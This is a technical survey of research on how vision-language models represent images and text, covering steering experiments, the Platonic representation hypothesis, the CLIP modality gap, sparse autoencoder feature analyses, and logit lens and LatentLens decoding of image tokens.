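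In the steering experiment, Tarng and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code of a smiley face and asked for a similar drawing. They chose features that were active on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, then raised or lowered them while the model wrote the code. Lowering a "say smile" feature produced a frown, or a straight mouth at intermediate strength, and also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Raising a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. They found that features like these, which make a word more likely in the output, worked better for steering than features that respond to the concept in the input. The model may therefore use different directions to recognise a smile and to draw one. They describe these results as preliminary and give examples instead of success rates.

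### One matrix between two networks

Joint training could explain why a feature learned from text also responds to a photo, since it could have taught the model to reuse its text features for images. Image encoders and language models may also represent the world in similar ways before they are connected, which would leave the connector little to translate.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested the second idea by joining frozen image encoders to the frozen language model GPT-J through one trained matrix. The neuron search in GPT-J described earlier used a model of this kind. The researchers compared three encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort pictures into named classes, and BEIT learned to fill in missing parts of pictures without labels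 or captions. A fourth encoder had random weights.

| Image encoder | Caption score | Right animal named | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that also appear in human-written captions. The model received four solved examples before answering the questions. Without any picture, GPT-J answered 37.0 per cent of them correctly, so BEIT's image tokens made its answers worse.

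The random encoder's score shows that the matrix alone is not enough. When the model named the wrong animal using BEIT, its answer was about as closely related to the right animal as its wrong answers with CLIP or NF-ResNet, at 0.80 on a scale up to 1. BEIT seems to convey that an animal is furry and lives in a forest, but often not whether it is a squirrel or a rabbit. After further training on class labels, BEIT's caption score rose to 45.3, above CLIP's, so most of the difference came from the labels rather than the encoder's design.

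Merullo and colleagues conclude that image encoders and language models represent concepts similarly, though mostly for coarse visual properties unless the encoder has learned from language. Their experiment can't determine how much of the result comes from this similarity and how much from GPT-J's ability to process unfamiliar input. GPT-J's layers may do some of the translation from image to text, as Schwettmann and colleagues concluded.

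### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data, including different modalities, are converging on one statistical model of reality, because photos and sentences are both projections of the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. One of the paper's arguments is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that can do many tasks. The researchers acknowledge that convergence is limited because some inputs carry information that others lack, as touch conveys shape but not colour.

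To measure convergence, they take $n$ pictures with captions. For picture $i$, they find the $k$ most similar pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption the $k$ most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common,

$$s_i = \frac{|\,\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{txt}}(i)\,|}{k},$$

averaged over all pairs. If two of ten neighbours match, $s_i$ is 0.2. The measure compares distances within each model, so it needs no map between them. It also can't detect shared directions: the toy model above would score a perfect 1. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better also agree more with vision models.

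Critics soon objected to the measure. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) describes most of the evidence as observational and coarse-grained, and instead proposes a way to align separately trained models.

 

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with far more data. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours. In a collection that small, the closest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores between models of the same modality were much more stable. Agreement across modalities held up only when the number of neighbours was set to one per cent of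 the collection, which tests broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, from November 2026, offers a partial defence. Using detailed human-written captions, the study found a correlation of 0.66 between language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their agreement with a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after a model shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement reached just above 0.3 across modalities, compared with about 0.5 within one modality. But these scores again come from 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

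Researchers also disagree about what to expect from larger models. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map can fully align existing vision and language representations, that the data cause this misalignment, and that scale won't remove it. They also report that VLMs built from better-aligned parts have fewer of the failures they studied. By contrast, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain training objectives, separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that both modalities depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Next-word prediction is not one of these objectives, which may be why language models align only partly with vision.

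All these measurements are of similarity, and none shows that a model uses what is similar. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested that by moving a word's vector from one model into another. For each word $t$, they computed the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases a model's tendency to write the word,

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \mathbf{J}_\ell^{\top} \mathbf{u}_t ,$$

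where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix and $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ is the average derivative of the last layer's vectors with respect to those at layer $\ell$. They then fitted a rotation between Llama-3.1-8B, which has only ever read text, and the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, using 1,446 words. "Dog" and "elephant" were not among them. When they rotated Llama's $\mathbf{v}_{\text{elephant}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}$ and added it to the patch vectors of a dog photo, Qwen's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". Such changes affected only the region of the picture where they added the vector.

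Qwen3-VL has trained on pictures with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 vision models trained only to sort photos into 1,000 classes. A rotation fitted on some class names let a language model's vectors steer these models towards other classes, and the reverse also worked. Murphy and Brostow count these models as free of text, but Merullo and colleagues would count the class labels as indirect language supervision, and their results with BEIT suggest that such supervision matters. The experiment shows that the two spaces align well enough for vectors from one to have an effect in the other. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, but it does not show that the spaces share a direction, because the researchers supplied the rotation.

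### A semantic hub inside one model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for sharing inside a single model, with no map added. They propose that a model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they arrive as English, Chinese, code, sound or pictures. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one brain region combines what separate sensory regions supply. Their first test is relative. A picture's vector should be more similar to that of its own caption than to that of an unrelated one:

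$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{picture}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{caption}}) > \text{sim}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{picture}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{other}}) .$$

This held on average across 1,000 pictures in both LLaVA and Chameleon. The condition is lenient because it can hold even if all pictures lie in one region of the space and all captions in another.

The intervention is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon pictures with two plain colours, such as red and blue, and asked which colours they contained. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the vectors at the red patches with a vector made from words, the unembedding vector for "green" minus the one for "red". Because the inserted vector might make the model write "green" without treating it as part of the picture, they counted a trial as a success only if the model named both green and the untouched blue. At the best layer, the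 intervention succeeded in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases.

So Chameleon's later layers can use a word's direction at an image position. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents red in a normal picture along the same direction, because the replacement erased the image information at that position. It also tested only four colours in one 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on both images and text from the start. Chameleon failed harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours, even without interference.

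An experiment with sound better addresses the concern about inserted words. Wu and colleagues played animal noises to an audio-language model and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the difference between two animals' word vectors moved the answer in the expected direction, even though the inserted word was not itself the answer.

Pictures and text may share representations of tasks as well as objects. When a model's input contains a few solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, a single internal vector can represent the task. Copying this "task vector" into a run without examples makes the model perform the task. *Task Vectors Are Cross-Modal* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024), which Wu and colleagues cite as parallel work, found that a vector from text examples can transfer a task to pictures. This is evidence that the vector affects the model's behaviour, not just that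 representations of text and pictures are similar. But the vector represents the task rather than the input, so the result leaves open whether a flag and the name of its country share a feature.

### When matching features only correlate

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the philosophical point that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about. A feature that is active on every photo of the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for the bridge, San Francisco, red towers in fog or lettering in the photos. Testing it on photos of other red bridges, photos of other places in San Francisco and photos with all printed words removed would help to separate these possibilities. If the feature responded to the fog or the lettering, it would match text about the bridge only because of which photos were chosen.

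A feature can also respond to exactly the right content without affecting the model's answers. To check for this, researchers would silence a text-trained feature for a particular bridge, then ask the model about that bridge in photos and in text. If the model could still name the bridge in a photo but could no longer discuss it in text, the feature would not be contributing to its answers about pictures. If both abilities suffered while answers about other bridges stayed intact, the feature would pass the strictest test of whether pictures and text share it.

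Wu and colleagues have ruled out mere correlation for colour words in Chameleon, but only in the sense that a direction taken from text is enough to change the model's output about a picture. Murphy and Brostow have done the same for object names, using a rotation, and Tarng and colleagues for drawings made of text. The published examples of Claude's image-responsive features don't rule out mere correlation. None of these experiments shows that the same feature is necessary for processing both a photo and a sentence.

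## The modality gap in jointly trained embedding spaces

CLIP's image vectors all lie in one region of the joint space and its text vectors in another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. It is unexpected because CLIP is trained to give a photo and its caption similar vectors, which should make it the easiest place to find features that pictures and text share. Image and text tokens also lie apart inside language models, but in a different space that comes from a different kind of training.

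### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They rescaled every vector to length 1 and defined the gap as the average image vector minus the average text vector, $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}$. In CLIP, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ had a length of 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photos. They also found gaps in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

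Another measure is linear separability, or how well a linear probe can distinguish image vectors from text vectors. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that two entries of these vectors are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. Most of the other entries have nearly the same average for images and text.

### How retrieval works across the gap

CLIP can find the right caption for a photo even though its image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the embedding space. A small example with four axes shows how. Two axes represent concepts (dog and car), one is active only for photos, and one only for text.

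| | dog | car | photo | text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Caption "dog" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Photo of a car | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Caption "car" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every vector has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries. The dog photo has a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with its own caption and 0 with the caption "car". Its cosine with the car photo is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it is closer to the car photo than to its own caption. Retrieval still returns the right caption because it only compares photos with captions, and 0.36 is higher than 0.

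The gap in this example is (0, 0, 0.8, −0.8), with a length of 1.13, and the photo entry alone separates the modalities perfectly. Deleting the photo and text axes and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 removes the gap without changing the ranking. The cosine is then 1 for matching pairs and 0 for mismatched ones.

### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the state of the networks before training. An untrained network gives almost the same output direction for every input. In an untrained ResNet, an image network, the average cosine similarity between two output vectors was 0.99. The outputs lie in a narrow cone, and each random initialisation produces a different cone. CLIP has two encoders, so its image and text embeddings start in two separate cones.

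To test how much the initial gap matters, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of CLIP. In the ordinary version, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which reduced the gap to 0.04, and training then widened it to 0.75. The initial gap therefore affects the size of the final one, but training produces a gap even when there is almost none at the start.

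The reason lies in the contrastive loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a single picture with vector $\mathbf{x}_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{(\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j \,-\, \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_i)/\tau}\Big) ,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the vector of the picture's own caption and each $\mathbf{y}_j$ that of another caption in the batch. CLIP averages this over all pictures and, with the roles swapped, over all captions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine count. CLIP learns its value, which ends up at 0.01. In the example above, the dog photo then has scores of 0.36 / 0.01 = 36 for "dog" and 0 for "car", and its loss is about 10⁻¹⁶. Removing the gap can hardly improve on that. At a temperature of 1, the loss would be 0.53 with the gap and 0.31 without it, so training would have a reason to close it.

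Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real embeddings. They moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards or away from each other and recalculated the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the original distance gave the lowest loss, while at higher temperatures a smaller gap did. Further training at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get stuck there. It proves that if the two modalities start as tight, well-separated clusters, the loss first removes the variation within each cluster along the direction of the gap. All image vectors then share one value in that direction and all text vectors share another, as on the photo and text axes of the example. If each vector's match is also its nearest neighbour in the other modality, attraction and repulsion along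 that direction cancel, and training aligns the clusters only in the remaining directions.

The gap can appear even with a single modality. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two image encoders the same architecture and initial weights, and trained them on pairs of views of handwritten digits. The outputs overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated as soon as training began. Mager and colleagues attribute the separation to the sum over non-matching pairs in the loss, which compares each vector only with vectors from the other encoder. Moving all of one encoder's outputs away from the other's makes the non-matching pairs less similar without improving the representation. When they also used non-matching pairs from within each modality, the gap shrank. On a set of captioned photos,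 training with this version of the loss gave retrieval as good as the ordinary loss did, and better image classification.

Errors in the training pairs may also favour a gap. Liang and colleagues simulated six picture–caption pairs on a sphere and found that closing the gap raised the loss at low temperatures when two of the pairs were mismatched, but not without the mismatch. In the dog and car example, if the two captions are swapped by mistake, the loss for the dog photo is about 36 with the gap and about 100 without it, because closing the gap increases every difference in cosine, including those that favour the "wrong" caption. Correctly labelled pairs have almost no loss either way, so even a few errors can make the overall loss lower with the gap.

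Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to unequal information in images and captions. A photo of a street contains far more than the caption "a red car", and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption will mention. This limits how similar matching vectors can become, so training lowers the loss by pushing non-matching pairs apart instead. Because the loss only compares images with captions, this drives the image and text embeddings apart. To test this explanation, they trained models on pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, and changed only how many attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions listed more attributes, and with complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. The same trend appeared in three CLIP models trained on web photos with whole, half or quarter captions.

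Together, these experiments rule out the simplest versions of two explanations. The initial cones can't be the whole cause, because a gap can appear without them, and complete captions can close the gap even when the cones are present. A gap also doesn't require one modality to contain more information than the other, since neither of Mager and colleagues' encoders received richer pictures. However, random rotation, cropping and noise meant that each view lacked some details of the other, which may also limit alignment. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after the researchers removed the previously suggested causes, and proposes calling it a "contrastive gap". The contrastive loss at a low temperature is the most plausible common factor, with initialisation, errors and incomplete captions affecting the gap's size. But much of the evidence comes from small models,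 and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) objects that most earlier studies tested their explanations on only a small number of pairs.

### Most features respond to one modality

The example has separate axes for concepts and modalities. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for the directions that real embeddings use. They trained SAEs on 600,000 vectors from captioned photos for each of four models: CLIP, its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learned by predicting its input piece by piece. For each feature $n$ with activation $f_n$, they calculated a modality score,

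$$\text{modality score}_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[f_n]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[f_n] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_n]} ,$$

which is 1 for a feature that is active only on pictures, 0 for one that is active only on text, and 0.5 for one that is equally active on both.

In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Weighting features by average activation made the pattern even clearer. The weighting matters because a few features account for most of the activation. In an SAE with 4,096 features for SigLIP2, the 512 most active accounted for about 99 per cent. These features were also more reliable. When the SAE was retrained from different random starts, the average similarity between dictionaries was only 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most active features.

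A feature that is active only on pictures might represent only "this is a picture". To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier for modality. Many of the most active features classified well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, so their directions were almost unrelated to modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain that an SAE keeps only the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. If pictures score slightly higher than text on a direction, the feature may pass the cut-off for pictures and miss it for text, even though the direction is relevant to both.

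How, then, do features for different modalities connect a photo to its caption? Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that they work in pairs, and measure this with the Bridge Score. For features $m$ and $n$ with directions $\mathbf{d}_m$ and $\mathbf{d}_n$, it is

$$B_{mn} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_m(\mathbf{x})\, f_n(\mathbf{y})\big]\;(\mathbf{d}_m \cdot \mathbf{d}_n) ,$$

where the average runs over matching pictures $\mathbf{x}$ and captions $\mathbf{y}$. The score is high if $m$ tends to be active on a picture when $n$ is active on its caption, and if the two directions are similar. For example, a feature for surfboards in pictures has high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The sum of all the scores is the average similarity of matching pictures and captions, as reconstructed by the SAE, so the Bridge Score divides that similarity among pairs of features.

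### Two dictionaries for the same vectors

An SAE could describe the dog and car example in two ways. A *paired* dictionary has one feature for each row of the table: dogs in photos, "dog" in text, cars in photos and "car" in text. A *shared* dictionary has one feature for each column: dog, car, photo and text. Both have four features and reproduce every vector exactly.

The two dictionaries also give the same total similarity. Suppose half the pairs are about dogs. In the paired dictionary, the two dog features are active together in half the pairs and have a cosine of 0.36, so their Bridge Score is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. In the shared dictionary, the dog feature has an activation of 0.6 for both the photo and the caption, so its Bridge Score with itself is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. But the paired dictionary needs only one active feature per vector, while the shared one needs two. Training an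 SAE to use as few features as possible therefore favors the paired dictionary, which makes each feature appear to belong to a single modality.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, propose a rule for choosing between such dictionaries. They assume that a feature for a truly shared concept has the same energy, or average squared activation, in both modalities:

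$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\big[f_n^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[f_n^2\big] .$$

In the shared dictionary, the dog feature has an energy of 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for both photos and text. In the paired dictionary, the feature for dogs in photos has an energy of 0.5 for photos and 0 for text.

Dhimoïla and colleagues built this preference into an "aligned" SAE by adding a term to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta \,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \cos\big(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_i), \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{y}_i)\big) .$$

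Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of all feature activations, $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. The added term pushes training towards features that a picture and its caption activate to a similar degree. In the example, the average cosine of the activations is 0 for the paired dictionary and 0.36 for the shared one, so training the aligned SAE would tend to favour the shared one.

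They first tested it on artificial vectors with known features and CLIP-like similarities. When the data contained shared features with equal energy, the standard SAE failed to recover them. Its activations matched the true ones with an average score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. Both reconstructed the vectors almost perfectly, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the failure. When the data violated the equal-energy assumption, both versions scored about 0.82, and the aligned SAE did not produce false shared features.

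### Removing the one-modality features

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both kinds of SAE on a million picture–caption pairs for each of six models. They divided the features into two-modality and one-modality features and calculated an alignment ratio, which is the total Bridge Score of all feature pairs that include a two-modality feature divided by the total for pairs of one-modality features. They also removed all one-modality features from the aligned SAE's reconstructions and measured the gap and retrieval accuracy again. A retrieval counts as correct if the matching item ranks first among 256.

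| Model | Alignment ratio, standard → aligned SAE | Gap before → after removal | Correct retrievals before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.72 → 0.04 | 88% → 76% |
| CLIP, larger | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.71 → 0.05 | 91% → 89% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 4.07 → 16.0 | 0.52 → 0.06 | 95% → 93% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 8.74 → 16.6 | 0.63 → 0.07 | 96% → 96% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.97 → 0.03 | 91% → 90% |
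| SigLIP2 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 1.08 → 0.05 | 31% → 31% |

The removal nearly eliminated the difference in averages. Retrieval accuracy fell by at most two percentage points in five of the six models and by 12 points in the smaller CLIP. On a different set of captioned photos, the average loss across the six models was about five points. So the claim that the gap disappears without harming performance holds for most of the models but not all.

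Dhimoïla and colleagues report a ratio of 1.48 for SigLIP2, which means that pairs including a two-modality feature account for about 60 per cent of the total Bridge Score, and pairs of one-modality features for the other 40 per cent. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that two-modality features carry the "entire" alignment between pictures and text.

Subtracting each modality's average from its vectors is a simpler way to close the gap, and it improved retrieval on the same data by one point on average. But it leaves a difference that the two standard measures can't detect. After this subtraction in the smaller CLIP, a linear classifier performed at chance, while a test based on the distance to a vector's tenth-nearest picture still distinguished the modalities 99 per cent of the time. Removing one-modality features lowered this to 63 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.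 The gap is therefore more than a constant offset, and one-modality features account for most of it.

Some of these features have a clear meaning. Dhimoïla and colleagues found picture features for badly cropped images and text features for name-dropping. The highest-energy features are nearly identical to one another, are never active together, and seem to be small variations on "this is a picture" or "this is text".

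### Why the two studies disagree

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that separate features in each modality connect images and text, while Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that the same features serve both. Part of the disagreement comes from how features are counted. Both studies find that one-modality features account for a large part of the total activation or energy, so a histogram weighted by activation will show few shared features even if there are many weak ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues also define two-modality features generously, as those that get between 5 and 95 per cent of their energy from images, although they report that most features are close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent and that the exact limits matter little.

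The rest comes from the choice of SAE. As the dog and car example shows, the same vectors can support both descriptions, and the SAE's training objective determines which one it finds. The aligned SAE's objective directly rewards shared features, which partly explains why it finds more of them. The reward is also stronger than the equal-energy assumption requires, because the added term compares each picture with its own caption, while the assumption concerns averages over all pictures and all text.

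Dhimoïla and colleagues found that $\beta$ had almost no effect below 0.0001. Above 0.001, the SAE satisfied the added term by learning useless features that are active on every input. The test on artificial data suggests that the added term doesn't make the SAE invent features, but it can't show which description is right for CLIP. In the artificial data, two different dictionaries produce exactly the same vectors, and the researchers set a parameter that determines which one counts as correct, but no such parameter is available for real embeddings.

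SAEs trained without the penalty provide better evidence that it doesn't create the result. An appendix to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* compares several types on the smaller CLIP. The standard SAE from the main comparison, which picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, had the lowest alignment ratio, at 0.33. The type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used reached 0.97. With eight times as many features, it reached 2.71, slightly above the aligned SAE's 2.69. The penalty therefore makes shared features easier to find in a small dictionary, but a larger dictionary can reveal them without it.

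The retrieval results also limit how much of the result the penalty could have created. The SAE processes each picture without its caption, so it can't copy information from one to the other. If the two-modality features alone are still enough to identify the right caption among 256 about 90 per cent of the time, the picture's vector must contain that much shared information. A purely paired dictionary would have no features left once the one-modality features were removed.

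The choice between shared and paired features makes no difference for CLIP, because CLIP only compares the finished vectors and both dictionaries give the same cosine. The choice would matter more in a language model, where later layers process the vectors further and might respond to one direction but not the other. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested only models with two encoders and leave open whether their result extends to models that generate text.

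### What the gap implies about shared meaning

A modality gap is weak evidence that pictures and text have separate meanings. Two untrained encoders have a gap before they represent any meaning, and a trained model can have a large gap and still retrieve almost perfectly. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to performance. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with a larger gap tended to perform slightly better, probably because other factors, such as model size, affect both the gap and performance. When they controlled for these factors, a smaller gap went with better performance.

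Closing the gap after training has mixed effects. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy on satellite photos from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent by reducing the gap, and on one set of everyday objects from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent by increasing it. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that moving the average image and text embeddings steadily closer on ten classification datasets eventually made accuracy worse, because the model's predictions can become concentrated on a few classes. In the dog and car example, removing the gap can't change any ranking, because every photo has the same value on the photo axis. Real embeddings vary along the directions that separate the modalities, so shifting and then rescaling them affects some classes more than others.

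Because of the gap, cosines between a photo and a caption can't be compared directly with cosines between two photos. A photo and a caption with a cosine of 0.36 can be a perfect match, while two photos with a cosine of 0.64 can have nothing in common. A search through a mixed collection of photos and captions would therefore tend to return items of the same modality as the query. The gap also leaves less room for error. In the example, the right caption scores 0.36 higher than a wrong one with the gap and 1 higher without it. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, reducing the gap makes a model's answer less likely to change when noise disturbs the vectors, and they confirmed this for many real models without a loss of accuracy.

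A test within each modality gives a stronger reason to doubt that the two modalities share a common structure. Schrodi and colleagues separately averaged the picture vectors and text vectors of each class in several image collections, then compared the order of each class's neighbours in pictures and in text. On a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the reverse), CLIP scored 0.34 for a collection with ten classes but about 0.5 for those with a hundred, the score two unrelated orders would give. CLIP can match a photo of a dog to the word "dog" even if dogs have different neighbours in pictures and in text.

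## What image tokens represent inside the language model

Image tokens, unlike CLIP's final vectors, still have to pass through the layers of a language model. Researchers disagree about the layer at which an image token begins to resemble language. Some put it at the first layer and others about three quarters of the way up, mostly because they compare the image token with different things.

### Decoding image tokens into words

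Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. For 170 photos with a fairly large object, they recorded the top-scoring vocabulary entry for every image token after each layer, then counted how many of the image tokens on the object had the object's name as their top entry. In the best layer for each photo, an average of 23.7 per cent did. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer.

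The count misses tokens that give a more specific description. On a patterned sweater, for example, some tokens gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond", and "cross". *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports a similar case in LLaVA, where tokens covering a plate are uninformative in early layers and give "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. Neo and colleagues were surprised that the logit lens works at image positions, since LLaVA is not trained to predict the next word there.

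Image tokens already carry information about objects in the early layers, even though the logit lens doesn't reveal it. In another experiment, Neo and colleagues replaced some of the 576 image tokens with an average image token before the first layer. They used only photos in which LLaVA couldn't identify the object from the rest of the scene, which they tested by covering the object with noise. When they replaced the tokens on the object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in 72 per cent of its descriptions and gave wrong answers to 87 per cent of specific questions. Almost nothing changed when they instead replaced 40 random tokens, or the few tokens with unusually long vectors, which some researchers had suspected of summarising the whole picture.

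The logit lens also works less well on other models. In Qwen2-VL-2B, it gave the right name for only 6.5 per cent of tokens, even in the best layer. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it often fails on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and attributes this to local image information spreading from image tokens to text tokens.

### Image tokens and text features at the same layer

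In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared image tokens with features from text. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 26 layers, and trained only a single matrix between them. Because Gemma didn't change, they could use SAEs that Google had already trained on the model's text vectors, one for each layer.

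Their first measure is the reconstruction error at layer $\ell$, averaged over $N$ image tokens:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} - \text{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The first measure is the error when the sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces an image token, which can be small if the token is close to a sum of a few text features. The second is the share of the SAE's features that are active. The third uses the three most active features across a picture's image tokens, after removing features that are active on too many inputs. GPT-4o checks whether the description of any of the three strongly matches something in the picture.

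The error and the number of active features fell, and matching descriptions became much more common, until all three measures levelled off around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with Gemma's text features in the early layers and fully mapped onto them by layer 18.

The first two measures may exaggerate the early mismatch. Image tokens often have far longer vectors than text tokens, and the squared error grows with length even if the direction is familiar. Length affects the third measure less, but a single matching feature anywhere in the picture counts as a match. The model is also weaker than most, answering 39.6 per cent of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 62.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

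### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that both vocabulary matrices are poor references for an image token. A word's vector changes as it passes through the layers and picks up context, so they compare image tokens with text vectors from inside the model. Their method, LatentLens, works as follows:

1. Run 2.99 million short descriptions of photo regions through the language model. Save the vectors of their word pieces at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end), with at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer.
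2. Take an image token at any layer and compute its cosine similarity with the saved vectors from all eight layers.
3. Find the five most similar vectors and look up the words and descriptions they came from.

For a patch of a clock tower, one of the closest vectors belongs to "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues scored the method by giving GPT-5 the photo, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words without their descriptions. An image token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the photo. The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 51 per cent agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.68.

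With LatentLens, 68 per cent of image tokens were interpretable, averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers tested. Comparing image tokens with the embedding matrix gave 32 per cent, and the logit lens gave 24 per cent. The test is lenient because it accepts words for things elsewhere in the picture. But when the connector had been trained for only 100 steps, 12 per cent of tokens passed, which gives a rough idea of the score expected by chance.

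They also checked whether the logit lens only needs an adjustment for each layer. The "tuned lens" in this table adds a small trained correction before the unembedding matrix. The figures are percentages of interpretable tokens.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
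| Qwen2 7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo 7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

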